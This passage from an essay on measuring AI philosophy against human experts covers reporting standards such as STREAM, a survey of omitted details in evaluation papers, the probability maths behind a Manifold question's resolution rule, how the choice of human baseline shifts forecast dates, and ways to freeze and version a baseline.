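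The team should also report how many drafts each side produced, who chose between them, any known AI use by the human authors, and every judge's scores. In STREAM's invented example of a good report, participants rated their own effort out of ten after the test, which is worth copying. If half the philosophers gave themselves a 4, readers would know not to treat the essays as the philosophers' best work.

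Finally, the report should state what result would have changed the team's conclusion and whether the team registered this in advance. STREAM includes both items. In the imagined study, the decision rule already specifies that result.

*Best Practice*, the 2026 guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, helps more with running the AI than with the human side. It covers neither expert assessments nor the interpretation of results. It does advise evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because otherwise they may fit the prompts to the test. In the imagined study, the developers could settle the prompts using other ethics questions before running the system on the 20 real ones. The report should also name the company that ran the model, since different providers can serve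 the same model with materially different abilities.

### How often researchers leave these facts out

Mei and colleagues checked how often researchers report such details when people assess long AI-written texts. They drew up 20 reporting criteria and applied them to 284 papers from leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They expected most papers to meet 15 or 16 of the criteria. The median paper met seven, only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20.

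| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| What the judges assessed, such as accuracy or coherence | 98% |
| Number of texts or other samples judged | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Where the researchers recruited the judges | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

These figures are generous, because a paper got credit for any information about an item, however little. Among papers that gave the number of judges, the median was three. Of the papers that described their judges, 13% used the researchers themselves, who were poorly placed to be impartial.

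A missing detail doesn't prove that the researchers skipped the step, since conference papers have page limits. But the essentials fit into one paragraph, as Mei and colleagues show by writing one about their own study. Their paragraph reports 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, though, while their methods section reports 81%. A team can avoid such slips by having a program copy each figure from the data into the text.

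AI companies' reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the details STREAM recommends reporting. All three included several of these details, but many others appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

### Rewriting an inflated claim

In their three-year philosophy study, Meng and colleagues write that by 2025 the AI's performance "decisively surpassed that of the human experts". Their paper does well on some of STREAM's items, giving the professors' number, fields and pay and stating that the researchers recruited participants through social media. But it gives no margin of error for either side's average, and its methods section doesn't state how long the professors had or whether they could consult books or use AI.

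The evidence supports a longer and less exciting claim:

In 2025, a small group of philosophy students and scholars scored anonymised answers to questions they had chosen. GPT-4.5's answers averaged 4.35 out of 5, and answers from 11 philosophy professors averaged 3.91. Each professor answered one randomly assigned question and received 40 RMB for the year. The researchers did not report a margin of error or how long the answers were.

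The revised wording omits "decisively" because nobody can tell how much of the lead was luck. It also replaces "human experts" with 11 professors, some of whom may have been writing outside their specialty. The result would still fit in a newspaper headline: "GPT-4.5 outscores 11 philosophy professors in small blind test".

### What the "encyclopedia-worthy" question measured

Under STREAM, developers also have to predict how a model's performance may change over the next three to six months, and when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. Outsiders make similar forecasts about philosophy, usually without defining the threshold. The question "When will AI match expert philosophers?" can't be answered until someone specifies the philosophers, the task and the judges.

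Jacob Pfau, who created the Manifold question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, planned to recruit three judges who had, or were studying for, a philosophy degree. Each judge would read summaries of four ideas, three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI, and rank them by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with each. The AI would pass with a judge if its idea ranked third or better, and the question would resolve as yes if the AI passed with two of the three judges.

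The AI's idea therefore had to beat only one of the three human ideas. If $p$ is the chance that a judge doesn't rank the AI's idea last, and the judges are independent, the chance of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| How often a judge ranks the AI's idea last | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|
| 25%, as if it were interchangeable with the human ideas | 84% |
| 50% | 50% |
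| 75% | 16% |

An idea that judges ranked last half the time would hardly be worthy of an encyclopedia, but it would have an even chance of passing. The selection of ideas also helped the AI, because Pfau would choose the AI's ideas to maximise their chance of success, while the human ideas would vary in how interesting they were.

In mid-December 2025, with the test about to start, traders put the chance of a yes at 16%. They may have expected three of the four judges to rank the AI's idea last. Or they may have thought more highly of the AI but expected it to fail a separate rule that its ideas be original. If an idea had already appeared online or in the literature, the answer would be no. Pfau would look for the most similar earlier work and show it to the judges, who would be unfamiliar with the topics, so the result could depend on how thoroughly he searched. One trader had bet on yes,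 expecting a plausible explanation of an existing idea to be enough, but switched sides when Pfau clarified the rule.

Pfau's own estimate was 60%, though he thought his calculation somewhat too generous. He guessed that an AI idea would beat a typical encyclopedia idea 25% of the time, then calculated its chance of beating at least one of three as if the comparisons were independent. But the same AI idea appears in all three, so a poor one will probably lose them all. If AI ideas were interchangeable with the encyclopedia's, his method would give an 87.5% chance of passing with one judge, when the true figure is 75%. If the quality of ideas follows the normal-curve model used earlier for the Dennett study, his 25% guess implies about a 44% chance of a yes.

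The outcome is hard to trace, but either answer would have been weak evidence. Suppose a reader thought it equally likely that the AI's ideas were interchangeable with the encyclopedia's or that judges would rank them last half the time. A yes would raise the probability that the ideas were interchangeable from 50% to 63%, and a no would lower it to 24%. A test with 30 judges, each reading a different AI idea, and at least 20 passes required would give stronger evidence, because interchangeable ideas would succeed 89% of the time and the weaker ones only 5%.

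Resolution rules can also differ from a question's apparent meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Ayatollah Khamenei would lose power in Iran. The rules also counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which, read literally, might include missing an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift.

Whether AI-written philosophy meets a forecasting question's criteria depends heavily on how much human help the rules allow. On Manifold's question about journal acceptance by 2028, a person may tell the AI to write a paper that meets the criteria but may not suggest how. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein describes how *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, for which Goldstein had supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. Because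 of that help, the article would not count towards Manifold's question, though it would count towards one about papers written mostly by AI.

### How the baseline moves the date

The three-year philosophy ratings show how much a forecast date can depend on the baseline. The AI's yearly averages (2.85, 3.75 and 4.35) give different answers to "When did AI pass the philosophers?":

| Human baseline | Level in 2025 | First test at which the AI was ahead |
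|---|---|---|
| The professors' 2023 average, kept fixed | 3.45 | 2024 |
| The professors' average in the same year | 3.91 | 2025 |
| Half a point above that year's average | 4.41 | Not by 2025 |
| One point above that year's average | 4.91 | Not by 2025 |

We know only that the AI passed the professors' average at some point between the 2024 and 2025 tests. A straight line between the two results puts the crossing about seven weeks after the 2024 test, but that date is unreliable because nobody tested anything in between and a new model can raise the score suddenly.

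The size of the shift is more informative. If the AI gains on people at a steady rate of $v$ points a year, raising the baseline by $\Delta b$ delays the crossing by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta b}{v}$$

In this study, the AI gained about half a point a year on the professors, so raising the baseline by half a point delays the crossing by about a year. If the AI had gained only a tenth of a point a year, the same change would delay it by five years. Two forecasters whose dates are years apart may therefore agree about AI progress but be using different philosophers as the baseline.

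The margin of error on the professors' average, estimated earlier at perhaps 0.34 to 0.47 points, also affects the forecast. Under the formula, it makes the crossing date uncertain by 8 to 11 months in either direction, even if the AI's scores are exact.

Extrapolation becomes unreliable near the top of a scale. A baseline of 4.91 is 0.09 points below the maximum, so an AI could pass it only with near-perfect marks from almost every judge. If leading philosophers' essays are that good, the study needs a harder scale or direct comparisons between essays.

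### Freezing and re-running a baseline

Any trend also depends on the human baseline being comparable from year to year. In the philosophy study, the professors' 0.46-point rise between 2023 and 2025 may have come from more generous judging, but some professors may also have started using AI. If the judges had rescored some of the 2023 answers in 2025, a rise of about 0.46 points would have pointed to more generous judging, while unchanged scores would have meant that the 2025 answers were probably better.

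To freeze a baseline, the team should store the human essays, the questions, the judges' instructions and every verdict. It should also keep the AI's essays, because developers withdraw old models. The human essays have to stay secret, or later models may train on them. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion to attract distinguished authors by promising to publish their work once judging ends. One solution is to publish half the essays at that point and the rest when the team retires the baseline. Authors would agree to this before they write. The team can also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them.

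When a new model appears, new judges should compare its essays with the stored human ones. They should also judge a few of the old model's essays again. If the old model now does much worse against the same human essays, the judges' standards have changed, or they have learned to recognise its style. On the earlier estimate, re-running the judging would cost about $114,000, a sixth as much as the original study.

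A frozen baseline can show only whether AI writes as well as philosophers did in 2026. To compare AI with current philosophers, the team needs to collect new human essays every few years, preferably some written with AI and some without. People who have relied on AI for years may write worse without it. The AI could then overtake unaided philosophers without improving, and the team would need the old essays to detect this.

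Version numbers help readers keep track of such changes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a three-part scheme for evaluations, which also suits baselines:

- Version 2.0.0 marks a significant change in design, such as new authors, new questions or different wording of what the judges have to decide.
- Version 1.1.0 marks an addition or adjustment, such as more judges for the same essays.
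- Version 1.0.1 marks the correction of an error, such as a missing footnote.

The team should state the baseline version with every published result. It shouldn't plot results from versions 1 and 2 on the same trend line unless it has tested at least one model on both. A baseline needs replacing if its essays leak. It also needs replacing if the AI wins nearly every comparison, because the results can no longer show which models are better. The team should then keep the old essays and add new ones by stronger authors.

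### A question that forecasters could answer

With a frozen baseline, a forecasting question can refer to particular essays instead of "expert philosophers". For the imagined ethics study, it might read:

> If a team re-runs version 1 of the ethics baseline in 2028, will judges choose the AI's essays at least as often as the philosophers', or at most 10 percentage points less often?

| Detail | Rule |
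|---|---|
| Human essays | The 80 stored essays, by 40 philosophers who had each published at least two articles on ethics in the previous ten years, with no known AI use |
| AI system | The publicly available model that ranks first on 1 January 2028 on a leaderboard named in advance |
| AI essays | One for each human essay, with any number of automated drafts up to $100 in computing costs and no human choosing or editing |
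| Judges | 64 ethicists who haven't read the essays before, making ten comparisons each |
| Yes | The 90% interval for the AI's share, counting ties as half, is entirely above 40% |
| No | The study finishes with any other result |
| Void | No study finishes by 31 December 2028, or the human essays leak before the judging |
| Disputes | A named panel decides, and its members may not bet |

The void rule matters because the study might never get funding. If an unfinished study counted as a no, a low forecast could mean either that forecasters doubted the AI or that they doubted anyone would pay for the test.

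A yes or no result still depends partly on luck. If the standard error is 3.3 points, as planned, an AI whose essays judges truly choose half the time would get a yes about 91% of the time. The chance of a yes would be about 45% if judges truly chose its essays 45% of the time, and 5% if they chose them 40% of the time. Forecasters can allow for this, and they could also predict the share itself, which is more informative than a yes or no.

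The organisers should ask forecasters the same question about several different years, and repeat it with a second baseline set by celebrated philosophers. Suppose forecasters give the AI an 80% chance against the published ethicists in 2028 and a 30% chance against the celebrated group. A question about "expert philosophers" could have produced either number, because it doesn't specify which group is meant.
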